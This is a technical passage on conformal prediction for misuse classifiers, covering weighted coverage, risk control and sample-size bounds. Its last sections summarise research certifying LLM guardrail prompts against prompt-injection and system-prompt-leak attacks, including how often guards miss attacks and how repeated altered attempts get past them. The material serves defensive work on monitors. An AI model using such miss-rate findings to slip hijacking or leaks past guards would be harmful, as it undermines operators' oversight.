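Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) found the same pattern in drug screening in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*. They asked for 90% coverage on four datasets and got it overall, but coverage of the rarer label fell to 64.8% when predicting whether a compound enters the brain, 38.9% for one kind of toxicity and 4.2% for toxicity in clinical trials. Class-conditional calibration restored that coverage on every dataset, with modestly larger prediction sets. Overall accuracy and coverage looked reassuring throughout, so an operator who monitors only those two wouldn't notice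 the problem.

Common categories can also have low coverage. In their 2023 paper, Ding and colleagues calibrated a classifier on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, whose categories are of similar size. Marginal coverage was 89.8%, but coverage was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. A common harm category can likewise have low coverage if it is hard to classify, perhaps because its requests look like ordinary ones.

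### Averaging the categories with chosen weights

Many operators will have too few examples for a separate threshold in every category. Label-weighted coverage keeps the average but replaces the base rates with weights *w*(*y*) that the operator chooses and that add up to one:

label-weighted coverage = sum over *y* of *w*(*y*) × (coverage of category *y*).

Weighted coverage equals marginal coverage when *w*(*y*) = *p*(*y*), and is called macro-coverage when all the weights are equal. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) gives a procedure that guarantees a chosen level of macro-coverage.

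1. Choose the weights and an error level α. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration request, and count the requests in each category, *N*(*y*).
2. Give each calibration request a weight of *w*(*y*)/*N*(*y*), where *y* is its true label. Each category's requests then add up to *w*(*y*) together, however many there are.
3. Find the largest of the values *w*(*y*)/*N*(*y*), call it Δ, and lower the error level to α′ = α − Δ.
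4. Go up the scores from the smallest, adding the weights, until the total reaches 1 − α′. The score at that point is the threshold for all labels.
5. If α′ is negative, return every label for every request. If a category has no calibration requests, put its whole weight at an infinite score.

Suppose the calibration set has 2,000 benign requests, 500 about fraud, 400 about intrusion and 50 about biological weapons, and each category has a total weight of 0.25. Each benign request then has a weight of 0.000125, and each request about biological weapons has a weight of 0.005, forty times as much. Because the largest weight is 0.005, the procedure uses the 95.5% weighted quantile of the calibration scores to get 95% label-weighted coverage.

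The correction accounts for the new request, as the "+ 1" did in the ordinary formula. Suppose the new request is about biological weapons. Its score is exchangeable with the 50 calibration scores in its category, so swapping it with any of them changes no probabilities. A swap moves a weight of 0.005 from one point in the sorted list to another, which can shift the level of the threshold by at most 0.005. The correction makes the procedure stricter by the largest such shift across categories, so it is large enough for every category. Averaging over all possible swaps then gives label-weighted coverage of at least 1 − α, whatever the category counts in the calibration set.

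The procedure needs fewer examples per category than setting a separate threshold for each one. It has to return every label because of a category only when *w*(*y*)/*N*(*y*) exceeds α, so a category needs about *w*(*y*)/α examples. At 95% coverage, a category with a weight of 0.25 needs about five examples, compared with 19 if it has its own threshold. If that category has no examples, the procedure still returns every label, because the full weight of 0.25 is placed at infinity and exceeds the 5% that the target allows. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let the operator choose the weights after seeing the counts, though not the scores, so a category with no examples can receive a weight near zero. That keeps the prediction sets small, but it removes the protection from the category for which the operator has the least evidence.

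The guarantee holds for any score, and the choice of score decides how large the sets are. Ding and colleagues, in their paper on long-tailed data, where a few categories are common and many are rare, show that the smallest sets include *y* when

*w*(*y*) × *p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*(*y*) ≥ *t*.

The fraction is the probability of the category after reading the request divided by its probability before. A value of 3 means the request makes the category three times as likely. A rare category can have a high value even if its probability is still small.

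Their tests used photographs of plants from 1,081 species. At 90% marginal coverage, ordinary sets contained 1.57 species on average, and 421 species had coverage below 50%. With separate thresholds, no species fell below 50%, but the average set grew to 780 species. Using the fraction as the score, still with marginal calibration, left 180 species below 50%, with an average of 2.57 species per set. In another test, they raised the weight of 33 threatened species by factors of up to 1,000. This improved coverage of those species and enlarged the sets slightly, with no detectable loss for the other species.

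Bhattacharyya and colleagues then tested the full procedure on two collections of photographs, one of plants and one of wildlife in general, keeping only the categories with enough test images. For 95% macro-coverage over 330 plant species, the average set held 4.4 species with the fraction as the score, 9.2 with the plain probability, and 263.4 with separate thresholds. Over 857 categories in the wildlife collection, the averages were 19.6, 30.2 and 826.9. They also gave the 33 rarest plants ten times the weight of the others and set a target of 90% weighted coverage. Ordinary marginal calibration with the plain probability reached only 65.6%, while the label-weighted procedure came within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

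Weighting rare categories will probably also add little to set size in a misuse classifier, if its scores distinguish those categories. The gap between 4.4 and 263.4 will not carry over, because it arises when there are hundreds of species and dozens can lack examples, each of which enters every set. A classifier with four labels can put at most four in a set, and even HaloGuard's 29 policies leave much less room for sets to grow.

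*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) extends the same idea from whether a label is in the set to graded losses, such as the share of an image's relevant pixels that a prediction misses. An operator whose requests can involve two kinds of misuse at once could use the share of true categories missing from the set as the loss. The method multiplies each example's loss by its group's weight divided by its base rate, so a request about biological weapons with a weight of 0.25 counts 2,500 times. At 95%, the correction then needs more than 50,000 random requests, of which about five would concern biological weapons, the same number as before. In the paper's tests on two image collections, the method was highly conservative.

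### What the average hides

A label-weighted guarantee can hold when coverage is low for one category if it is high for the others. With four equal weights, coverage of 100% for benign, fraud and intrusion and 80% for biological weapons averages 95%. The guarantee therefore holds even though the service misses 20 of the day's 100 requests about biological weapons. In the calibration set above, the threshold could lie below nine of the 50 scores for biological weapons if it lay below none of the scores for the other categories.

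A marginal coverage guarantee of 1 − α ensures only that a category with weight *w* has coverage of at least 1 − α/*w*. At 95% marginal coverage, a category with weight 0.25 is guaranteed at least 80% coverage, and one with weight 0.5 at least 90%. A category with weight below 0.05 has no guaranteed coverage, so marginal coverage guarantees nothing for any of the harm categories in the invented service.

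The operator can raise the floor by lowering α, but this removes the saving in data. A floor of 99% requires α to be at most 0.01 × *w*. The correction requires at least *w*/α examples, which is then at least 100, while a separate threshold with the same guarantee requires 99. Label-weighted calibration needs fewer examples because its guarantee for each category is weaker.

The two methods can be combined. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that an operator can satisfy several weighted guarantees at once by computing a threshold for each and using the loosest. One guarantee could put all its weight on biological weapons. But the loosest threshold applies to every label, so a demanding target for one category makes the sets larger everywhere. To limit this growth, an operator can keep the label-weighted sets and add "biological weapons" whenever that label passes its own threshold. Adding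 a label can't lower the coverage of any category, so both guarantees hold, and only the gravest category needs its 99 examples.

### One rule for inclusion costs and miss weights

Suppose including a label costs *l*(*y*), and the operator puts a miss weight *v*(*y*) on the coverage of each category, with the miss weights adding up to one. The operator wants the lowest average inclusion cost, subject to

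sum over *y* of *v*(*y*) × (coverage of category *y*) ≥ 1 − α.

Take a request *x* that arrives with probability *p*(*x*), and consider adding *y* to its set. The average cost rises by *l*(*y*) × *p*(*x*). The coverage of category *y* rises by the share of that category's requests that look like *x*, which by Bayes' rule is *p*(*y*|*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*p*(*y*). Multiplying by *v*(*y*) gives the gain in weighted coverage. Dividing the gain by the cost cancels *p*(*x*), and the Neyman–Pearson argument from the previous section applies without change. The best sets include *y* whenever

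*v*(*y*) × *p*(*y*|*x*) / (*p*(*y*) × *l*(*y*)) ≥ *t*.

The rule combines two published arguments. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024) derives the case of marginal coverage, where *v*(*y*) equals *p*(*y*) and the rule reduces to *p*(*y*|*x*)/*l*(*y*). Ding and colleagues' long-tail paper derives the case where every label has the same cost. Neither paper's experiments test the combined rule.

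The table applies the rule to the question about the bacterial culture. The training shares are based on the assumption that 35% of the classifier's training requests were harmful, about the proportion in HaloGuard's records. The other numbers in the second and third rows are also invented.

| | Benign | Fraud | Intrusion | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
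| Share of training requests | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Miss weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Inclusion cost | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Ratio | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

For biological weapons, the ratio is 0.4 × 0.15/(0.05 × 10) = 0.12. If calibration gives a threshold of 0.08, the prediction set is {benign, intrusion, biological weapons}. The rule that uses only inclusion costs would give {benign, intrusion}, because its ratio for biological weapons is 0.15/10 = 0.015, which is below its earlier threshold of 0.05. The prediction set for the birthday verse is still {benign}.

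The second row uses training shares because *p*(*y*|*x*) and *p*(*y*) have to describe the same mixture of requests. If the operator divided by live base rates instead, the verse's 0.2% probability of biological weapons would appear to be 20 times the average, and its prediction set would include that label. This kind of mistake makes the sets larger than necessary but doesn't break the guarantee, which holds for any fixed score.

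To get the guarantee, the operator uses the negated ratio as the nonconformity score and runs the label-weighted procedure with *v*(*y*) as the weights. The miss weight therefore affects both the score and the calibration, while the inclusion cost affects only the score. This prevents the failure in which a high inclusion cost removed biological weapons from every set and recalibration couldn't bring the label back. Here the category carries 40% of the calibration weight, so weighted coverage could not exceed 60% if its label were missing from every set. The procedure therefore has to loosen the threshold until the label returns.

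Calibrating a separate threshold for each category would cancel the effect of both kinds of cost. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that class-conditional calibration gives the same sets when all of a category's scores are multiplied by a constant. For example, halving every ratio for biological weapons also halves that category's threshold, so the sets stay the same. An operator who calibrates this way can account for the costs only through the error levels.

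The weight *v*(*y*) applies to a category's coverage, not to the harm of a single miss. Suppose that each missed request in category *y* does harm *m*(*y*), and let *p*(*y*) be the category's live base rate. The expected harm is then proportional to *p*(*y*) × *m*(*y*) × (miss rate of *y*), so *v*(*y*) should be proportional to *p*(*y*) × *m*(*y*). Fraud requests are 60 times as common as requests about biological weapons, so giving the two categories equal weights implies that one missed request about biological weapons is as bad as 60 missed fraud requests.

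An operator who thinks the true figure is 10,000 has to give biological weapons about 167 times the weight of fraud. Biological weapons then have nearly all the weight, so at a 95% target the guarantee would allow the sets to leave out every fraud request. Fraud therefore needs its own threshold, which takes 19 examples at an error level of 5%.

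## Bounding the rate of missed harmful requests

Weighted coverage still only counts whether the true label is in the set. An operator may want to limit the harm from missed requests directly, or the share of attacks that a guard lets through. For problems where different mistakes cost different amounts, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point to risk control. The operator chooses a loss and a limit, then uses the calibration set to find a threshold that keeps the average loss below the limit. (A miss in this section is a harmful request whose true category is absent from its prediction set. In the guardrail experiments at the end, it is an attack that the guard allows.)

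### Conformal risk control

Each label *y* has a weight *w*(*y*). The loss for a request is *w*(*Y*) if its prediction set leaves out the true label *Y*, and 0 otherwise. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, illustrate such a loss with brain scans, where leaving out "stroke" has a loss of 100 and leaving out "normal" has a loss of 0.1. For the invented service, the weights are 1 for benign, 20 for fraud, 20 for intrusion and 100 for biological weapons. The limit α then applies to the average loss per request instead of a probability.

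*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for setting the threshold. Let λ be a parameter that makes the prediction sets larger as it increases, such as the threshold on the nonconformity score.

1. For each λ, compute the average loss *R̂*(λ) over the *n* calibration requests.
2. Let *B* be the largest loss that any request could cause, here 100.
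3. Use the smallest λ for which

   (*n* × *R̂*(λ) + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

4. If no λ satisfies this, use the largest one, which must itself keep every loss within α. A setting that puts all labels in every set does so.

The expected loss on the next request is then at most α. When all weights equal 1, the rule is the ordinary split conformal procedure. For 19 requests and α = 0.1, it requires (misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1, where misses include omitted benign labels. This allows one miss, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, as before.

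The proof extends the earlier rank argument. Suppose the operator could also see the new request's loss, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average over all *n* + 1 losses is at most α. This setting depends on which requests are in the collection, not on their order. By exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is the average loss over the collection, which is at most α. Because the operator can't see the new loss, they use the worst value, *B*, in its place, and so never pick a smaller setting than λ′. Since the loss never rises as the sets grow, the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most α.

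That last step fails for a loss that can rise as the sets grow. If the operator added a penalty for listing a harm category on a benign request, for example, larger sets would reduce the loss from misses but increase the loss from false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses of this kind, the expected loss under their rule comes arbitrarily close to *B*, whatever limit the operator chose. They suggest replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This doesn't help with false alarms, because the most cautious setting lists every harm category on every benign request, so the replacement loss would include that penalty at every setting.

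*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. A non-increasing loss keeps the chosen setting stable when one request is removed from the data, and that stability is enough for the guarantee. A method that is stable for another reason can therefore also control the loss. For a misuse classifier, though, it is simpler to leave over-refusals out of the loss, limit the misses, and choose the least disruptive setting that meets the limit.

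The weights can also determine which labels enter the set first. Bates and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities are known, the smallest sets for a given average loss include every label *y* for which *w*(*y*) × *p*(*y*|*x*) is above a threshold. Here *w*(*y*) is the harm of one missed request, which the previous section called *m*(*y*). For the question about the bacterial culture, the products are 0.62 for benign, 1.0 for fraud, 3.6 for intrusion and 15 for biological weapons, so "biological weapons" enters the set first, whereas ranking by probability put it third. Dividing the product by the inclusion cost gives the previous section's combined rule.

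Bates and colleagues tested the weighted loss on ImageNet photographs. They gave each of the 1,000 categories a random weight between 0 and 1, calibrated on 30,000 images and evaluated on 20,000. Over 100 random splits, the method kept the loss at the intended level with prediction sets of reasonable size. Weights between 0 and 1 don't test the main difficulty in misuse detection, where one weight may be a hundred times another.

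### The price of large weights

The rule sets aside *B*/(*n* + 1) of the limit for the new request, whose loss is unknown. With *B* = 100 and *n* = 9,999, this is 100/10,000 = 0.01, so a limit of 0.01 can be met only by a setting with zero loss on the calibration set.

Suppose the invented service sets α = 0.05. The total budget is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. The rule reserves 100 of this, which leaves 400 for the calibration requests. A random sample of 9,999 requests would contain about 9,899 benign requests, 60 about fraud, 39 about intrusion and one about biological weapons. If a setting leaves out the true label for 100 benign requests, nine fraud requests and five intrusion requests, the loss is 100 + 180 + 100 = 380, so the setting passes. Two more missed fraud requests would raise the loss to 420, and the setting would fail.

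The reserve can also make the threshold stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1) when requests are independent and their losses do not jump at the same threshold. In the example, the expected loss lies between 0.03 and 0.05, so the operator may end up with larger sets than the limit requires.

Even a weight of 100 doesn't protect the most serious category here. Missing every request about biological weapons adds only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to the average loss, well within the limit of 0.05. To force that category's miss rate below 1%, the weight would have to be at least 0.05/(0.0001 × 0.01) = 50,000. *B* would then also be 50,000, and keeping the reserve within the limit would take about a million random requests. These would include about 100 on biological weapons, roughly as many as the 99 needed to set a separate threshold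 for the category.

Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, start from a version of the rule that replaces *B* with *U*(λ), a bound on the loss that any request could still cause at the setting λ. For the weighted loss, this helps only if some label is always in the set. If the service put "biological weapons" into every set, the largest remaining loss would be 20 and the reserve would fall to 0.002. Otherwise, the classifier might give almost no probability to "biological weapons" for a request that is about them, so *U*(λ) stays at 100.

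They add a way to use the budget that the rule leaves over. For each request that could arrive next, they compute how much of the budget (*n* + 1)α would remain if each of the *n* + 1 requests in turn were treated as the new one. They divide the remainder equally among the requests, then loosen the setting as long as no possible request's loss rises by more than its share. The result is never more cautious than the original rule and keeps the guarantee. On CIFAR-100 photographs, with 50 calibration images and a limit of 15%, repeating this step raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the average set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

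The equal shares would not help the hypothetical service, because each share is at most α, or 0.05, while leaving out one more true label raises a request's loss by at least 1. The step helps only when the loss rises gradually.

### Requests with several true categories

A request for help breaking into a laboratory's network to steal pathogen data belongs under both intrusion and biological weapons. So far we have assumed that the operator picks one label for such requests. Risk control removes the need for this, because the loss can be the weighted share of the true categories that the set leaves out:

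loss = (total weight of the true categories left out)/(total weight of all true categories).

With weights of 20 for "intrusion" and 100 for "biological weapons", a set that contains only "intrusion" has a loss of 100/120, or about 0.83. A set that contains only "biological weapons" has a loss of 20/120, or about 0.17. Adding a label never raises the loss, as the guarantee requires.

This loss is never more than 1, so the reserve is only 1/(*n* + 1) however large the weights are. But the weights only affect the loss when a request has more than one true category. If it has just one, the loss is 0 or 1, so a missed fraud request counts as much as a missed request about biological weapons. An operator who wants the second miss to count more has to multiply the share by a weight for the request, which makes *B* large again.

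Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a limit on the unweighted share of objects missed in photographs that contain several of 80 kinds of object. With 4,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the share missed averaged 9.96% over 1,000 random splits.

*Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (Örnbratt, 2025), a master's thesis, studies Wikipedia comments, which are a closer match to misuse requests and can carry several toxicity labels at once. Örnbratt trained a language model to score each label and calibrated each label separately. This gives every label its own coverage guarantee but does not limit the share of a comment's labels that are missed. Coverage was reliable over a range of error levels, but rare labels caused difficulties, as did the guarantee's sensitivity to changes in annotation quality and in the comments over time. Both problems would probably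 be worse for misuse requests, where the most serious categories are the rarest.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one calibration set

Like marginal coverage, the guarantee of conformal risk control is an average over calibration sets as well as new requests, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in their textbook. But an operator calibrates once and uses the resulting threshold for weeks, so the miss rate of that particular threshold matters in practice.

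For ordinary conformal sets, if the requests are independent and no scores tie, long-run coverage varies across calibration sets exactly according to a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*, where *k* is the position of the threshold in the sorted scores. With *n* = 99 and α = 0.05, *k* is 95, so the mean coverage is 95% and the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. Coverage is below 95% for about 44% of calibration sets and below 90% for about 2.5%. If the 99 calibration requests were all about fraud, an operator would have about a 2.5% chance of missing fraud at more than twice the intended rate.

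The same thing happens with other losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues controlled the share of tumour pixels missed in images of gut polyps, using 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 splits, the measured loss averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have exceeded the limit in a large share of the splits.

Bates and colleagues define a stronger guarantee, with a confidence level 1 − δ:

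P(average loss at the chosen setting ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers only to the draw of the calibration set. At δ = 0.05, at most one calibration set in 20 leads to a threshold that breaks the limit. The proof assumes independent draws from the same distribution, which is stronger than exchangeability.

To keep the true average loss below α with probability at least 1 − δ, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on that loss for each setting λ, which the true loss exceeds with probability at most δ. The operator then chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that setting and at every larger one. Because the loss never rises as λ increases, the operator does not need to correct for testing many settings.

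Their simulations suggest that keeping the bound within about 10% of the true loss takes about 1,000 calibration points for a limit of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. These figures apply to losses of at most 1. With weights up to 100, the operator first divides the loss and the limit by 100, so a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.0005, which is stricter than any in the simulations.

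The choice of bound matters for such graded losses. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested three bounds using language models that extract names, answer questions, classify text and produce structured data. At strict limits, Hoeffding's bound, which ignores how much the losses vary, certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. A bound that uses the variance of the losses certified 72, and one based on sequential betting certified 80. At looser limits, Hoeffding's bound sometimes did better than the variance-based one.

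### How many harmful examples a limit requires

A plain miss is a yes-or-no loss, and for such losses Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If a setting misses *k* of *m* harmful calibration requests, the bound is the miss rate *r* at which *k* or fewer misses would occur with probability exactly δ. At any true rate higher than *r*, that probability would be less than δ.

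If the true miss rate is *r*, the probability of observing no misses in *m* harmful examples is (1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With no observed misses, the operator can therefore certify a miss-rate limit of α once (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup> ≤ δ. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), *m* must be at least 59, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is about 0.048. The table gives the number of harmful examples needed for other limits and for one or two observed misses. Its second column gives the minimum for a guarantee that holds only on average.

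| Limit on the miss rate | Average guarantee, no miss | 95% confidence, no miss | 95% confidence, one miss | 95% confidence, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Confidence in the particular threshold requires about three times as many examples. The hypothetical service receives 100 requests a day about biological weapons, so certifying a 0.1% limit for them would take a month of these requests, all correctly labelled and none missed. As with separate thresholds, the examples must be a fair sample of all harmful requests, not only those the classifier flagged.

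These counts hold for one setting chosen in advance. An operator who tries several settings and keeps one that happens to show no misses is more likely to wrongly conclude that the miss rate is within the bound.

### Testing many settings at once

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests, so the loss does not have to fall steadily.

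1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, test the hypothesis that its average loss is above α. The p-value is the highest probability of a calibration result at least this good if the hypothesis is true. For a setting with no misses among *m* harmful requests, it is (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>.
3. Keep the candidates whose p-values are small enough, after a correction that limits the chance of keeping even one bad candidate to δ.
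4. Deploy any candidate that remains.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, 95% confidence and a 1% limit, the number of harmful requests that must be tested without a miss rises from 299 to 597. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this increase. The operator orders the candidates in advance, for example from the most cautious threshold to the loosest, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure.

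Since the guarantee covers all the remaining candidate settings together, the operator can choose the one with the fewest over-refusals on the same calibration data. Unlike the earlier method for choosing λ, the penalty for inclusion costs, this does not require separate labelled requests. The operator can also impose several limits, such as one for each harm category, and keep only the settings that satisfy all of them.

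*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of guarantee to AI-written medical summaries. Conformal risk control limited the chance that a summary contained an unsupported sentence without a warning. Learn-then-test limited the share of wrongly omitted source sentences that the system failed to show to a clinician. Both limits were 15%, and the learn-then-test guarantee had 95% confidence. Over 100 random splits of five datasets, the average error was 5.7% to 12.8% for unsupported sentences and 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions. Omission errors were generally further below the limit, as one would expect from the stronger guarantee, but the two losses differ, so these results don't show how much of the extra margin the guarantee caused.

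The system that Bedi and colleagues studied showed a clinician a sentence only if it passed two thresholds, one for importance and one for absence from the summary. They show that calibrating one threshold and adding the other afterwards can break the guarantee, because the added threshold filters out some true omissions. An operator who calibrates a misuse classifier and later decides to act only on flags from new accounts makes the same mistake. The operator can use learn-then-test to calibrate both rules together.

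The drawback in that study was the work left to clinicians, who had to review 62% to 72% of the source sentences on the three datasets with long, heavily compressed documents.

### Certifying the instructions of a guardrail

Some guards have no score to calibrate. An operator can turn a general-purpose language model into a guard by writing a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each input) and having it answer "block" or "allow". Many hosted models don't return the probabilities behind that answer. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (2026), Jawad, Landeau and colleagues select the prompt itself with a statistical guarantee. Prompts have no natural order from loose to strict, so methods that move one threshold don't apply.

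They write *R*(*p*) for the share of attacks that a guard with prompt *p* allows, and *U*(*p*) for the share of benign inputs that it allows. The problem is to

maximise *U*(*p*), subject to *R*(*p*) ≤ α,

with the limit holding at 90% confidence. This expresses unequal costs without putting a price on either error. The operator fixes a tolerable miss rate and then refuses as few benign inputs as possible.

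#### Writing a pool of prompts, then testing it

The simpler method, CPS (certified prompt search), applies learn-then-test to prompts. It draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs an existing prompt optimiser, GEPA, on each to get 20 candidate prompts. It then runs every candidate on separate certification data and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound on its miss rate, using a stricter confidence level for each candidate (δ = 0.1/20 = 0.005). CPS keeps the prompts whose bound is at most α and deploys the one that allows the most benign inputs. If no prompt qualifies, it returns none.

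The required margin below the limit shrinks as the amount of data grows. The smallest prompt-injection dataset had 149 attacks for certification, so a candidate could miss at most five (3.4%) and still pass a 10% limit. The largest had 903, so a candidate could miss about 67 (7.4%).

Jawad and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the deployed prompt's true benign pass rate is within √(2 ln(2*N*/δ′)/*b*) of the best among the certified prompts, where *N* is the number of candidates, *b* is the number of benign certification examples and δ′ is an additional error probability. With 20 candidates, 897 benign examples and δ′ = 0.1, this tolerance is about 12 percentage points, so this part of the guarantee is weak.

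#### Rewriting prompts with feedback

CPS can only choose from its pool. CRISP, the other method, uses the test results to write better prompts. In each of 20 rounds, it makes up to two rewrites. It takes the certified prompt with the highest benign pass rate on the training data and has a language model rewrite it to admit benign inputs it wrongly blocked. It also takes the uncertified prompt with the lowest training miss rate and has the model rewrite it to block attacks it missed. Each request includes a few of these errors, all from the training data.

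Later prompts now depend on earlier test results, so after enough rounds the search could overfit the certification data. The Bonferroni correction would also no longer hold, because nobody listed the candidates in advance. CRISP therefore puts a procedure called Guess-and-Check between the search and the certification data, so that the data can serve as a reusable holdout.

1. *Guess.* It computes the upper bound on the miss rate from the training data. If that is already above α, it rejects the prompt without touching the certification data.
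2. *Check.* Otherwise it computes the bound from the certification data. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, it releases the training bound, and the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. *Round.* If the check fails, it releases a rounded version of the certification result plus a safety margin, and charges the failure to a limited budget. When the budget no longer allows a valid rounding, the search stops.

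The validity proof relies on the search using only the check results from the certification data. Given the training data and the rewriting model's random choices, the possible check results determine every prompt that CRISP could write, so one could draw the whole tree of possible searches before seeing the certification data. Guess-and-Check divides the 10% error probability over all branches of this tree, which keeps the chance of certifying any bad prompt within 10%. CRISP uses the benign certification examples only at the end, to choose among the certified prompts.

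#### Results on attacks and leaks

Jawad and colleagues used four text datasets. BIPIA contains documents, some with hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Deepset contains 661 user messages, some of which attempt such hijacking directly. The third dataset is for detecting replies that reveal an AI system's confidential system prompt, and combines 300 public examples with 196 that the team generated with a red-teaming tool. The fourth, from the BeaverTails collection, is for detecting replies that disclose private information. The team used 20% of each dataset for training, 60% for certification and 20% for testing. The certification data held 903, 149, 140 and 889 harmful examples respectively.

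The table shows test results for the two hijacking datasets, with two small OpenAI models as guards. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks missed, then the percentage of benign inputs allowed. "None" means the method certified no prompt.

| Guard model and limit | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 6 / 84 | 2 / 58 | None | 2 / 83 |
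| GPT-4o mini, 20% | 12 / 86 | 11 / 86 | 5 / 97 | 13 / 95 |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | 25 / 88 | 20 / 86 | 16 / 96 | 11 / 96 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 10% | None | 1 / 78 | None | 4 / 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 20% | None | 14 / 85 | 9 / 99 | 5 / 99 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 30% | 17 / 86 | 18 / 89 | 15 / 100 | 9 / 100 |

Every certified prompt kept its test miss rate within the limit. The unoptimised starting prompt with GPT-4o mini missed 60% of the attacks in BIPIA and 29% in Deepset. Prompt optimisers that maximise average accuracy missed 19% to 37% of the BIPIA attacks. The best specialised classifier, PIGuard, missed 15% of the BIPIA attacks and allowed 86% of benign documents, close to the results of the certified prompts at the 20% limit.

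CPS failed to certify a prompt in four of the 12 settings, while CRISP succeeded in all 12. Too little data could explain the failures on Deepset, where a candidate could miss at most five attacks. It does not explain the failure on BIPIA at the 20% limit, where a prompt that missed about 16% of the attacks would have passed but all 20 candidates missed more.

In the leak tests, GPT-5.4 mini was the guard and the limit on missed leaks was 30%. On system-prompt leaks, CPS missed 21% and allowed 78% of benign replies, while CRISP missed 8% and allowed 60%. On private information, CPS missed 15% and allowed 97%, while CRISP missed 22% and allowed 96%. MIPROv2, an ordinary optimiser, did at least as well as CRISP on both datasets, missing 6% of system-prompt leaks and 13% of private-information leaks while allowing 65% and 97% of benign replies. The certified methods provide assurance before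 deployment, but they don't always perform better than an ordinary optimiser.

A single split can meet the limit by luck, so Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP with GPT-4o mini on each draw. At the 20% limit, it certified a prompt in 49 draws, and the test miss rate was within the limit in all 49. At 30%, it succeeded in all 50. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so the method is conservative and probably blocks more benign inputs than necessary. Most of the improvement comes early in the search. In a separate run on BIPIA at 20%, the starting prompt failed certification, but one rewrite passed and allowed 50% of benign test documents. That share reached 83% by the tenth round and stayed there through the fortieth.

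In another test, an attacker could try up to 100 altered versions of each attack, and the attack counted as missed if any version got through. With GPT-4o mini as the guard, the prompt from the optimiser GEPA missed 80% of attacks after 100 tries, while CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit missed at most 7%. The test used only 30 attacks. CRISP's prompt had also blocked 42% of benign documents in the main test, so some of its resistance comes from blocking a lot of documents.

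The certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their work on conformal risk control that an operator can account for a known family of alterations by giving each calibration request the highest loss over all its altered versions. The limit then holds for that family, but not for other alterations an attacker may find.

Of the experiments in this section, these are the closest to misuse detection because they use text and real attack attempts, but the datasets contain hijacking and leaks instead of requests for fraud or weapons. The guard answers only yes or no, and Jawad and colleagues leave policies with several categories to future work. The limits were also loose. To certify one of 20 prompts for a 1% miss rate with the CPS method, the operator would need 528 harmful examples with no misses, or about 5,300 for a 0.1% miss rate. An operator with several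 harm categories would need a set of that size for each category.

If no prompt passes, better statistics may not help. Kotte shows that if a system's error rate μ is above the limit α, and the limit applies to the cases it decides itself, it must hand over at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases. A guard that misses 30% of attacks could meet a 5% limit only by handing over at least 26% of the harmful requests. A real guard would have to hand over more, because reaching this bound requires identifying exactly which of its decisions are wrong.

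## From a set of categories to answering, refusing or escalating

A prediction set lists the categories a request may belong to, but the service still has to do something with the request. It can answer, refuse or escalate it, and each choice has an action loss that depends on the request's true category. (A miss in this section is a harmful request that the service answers.)

### Two simple rules

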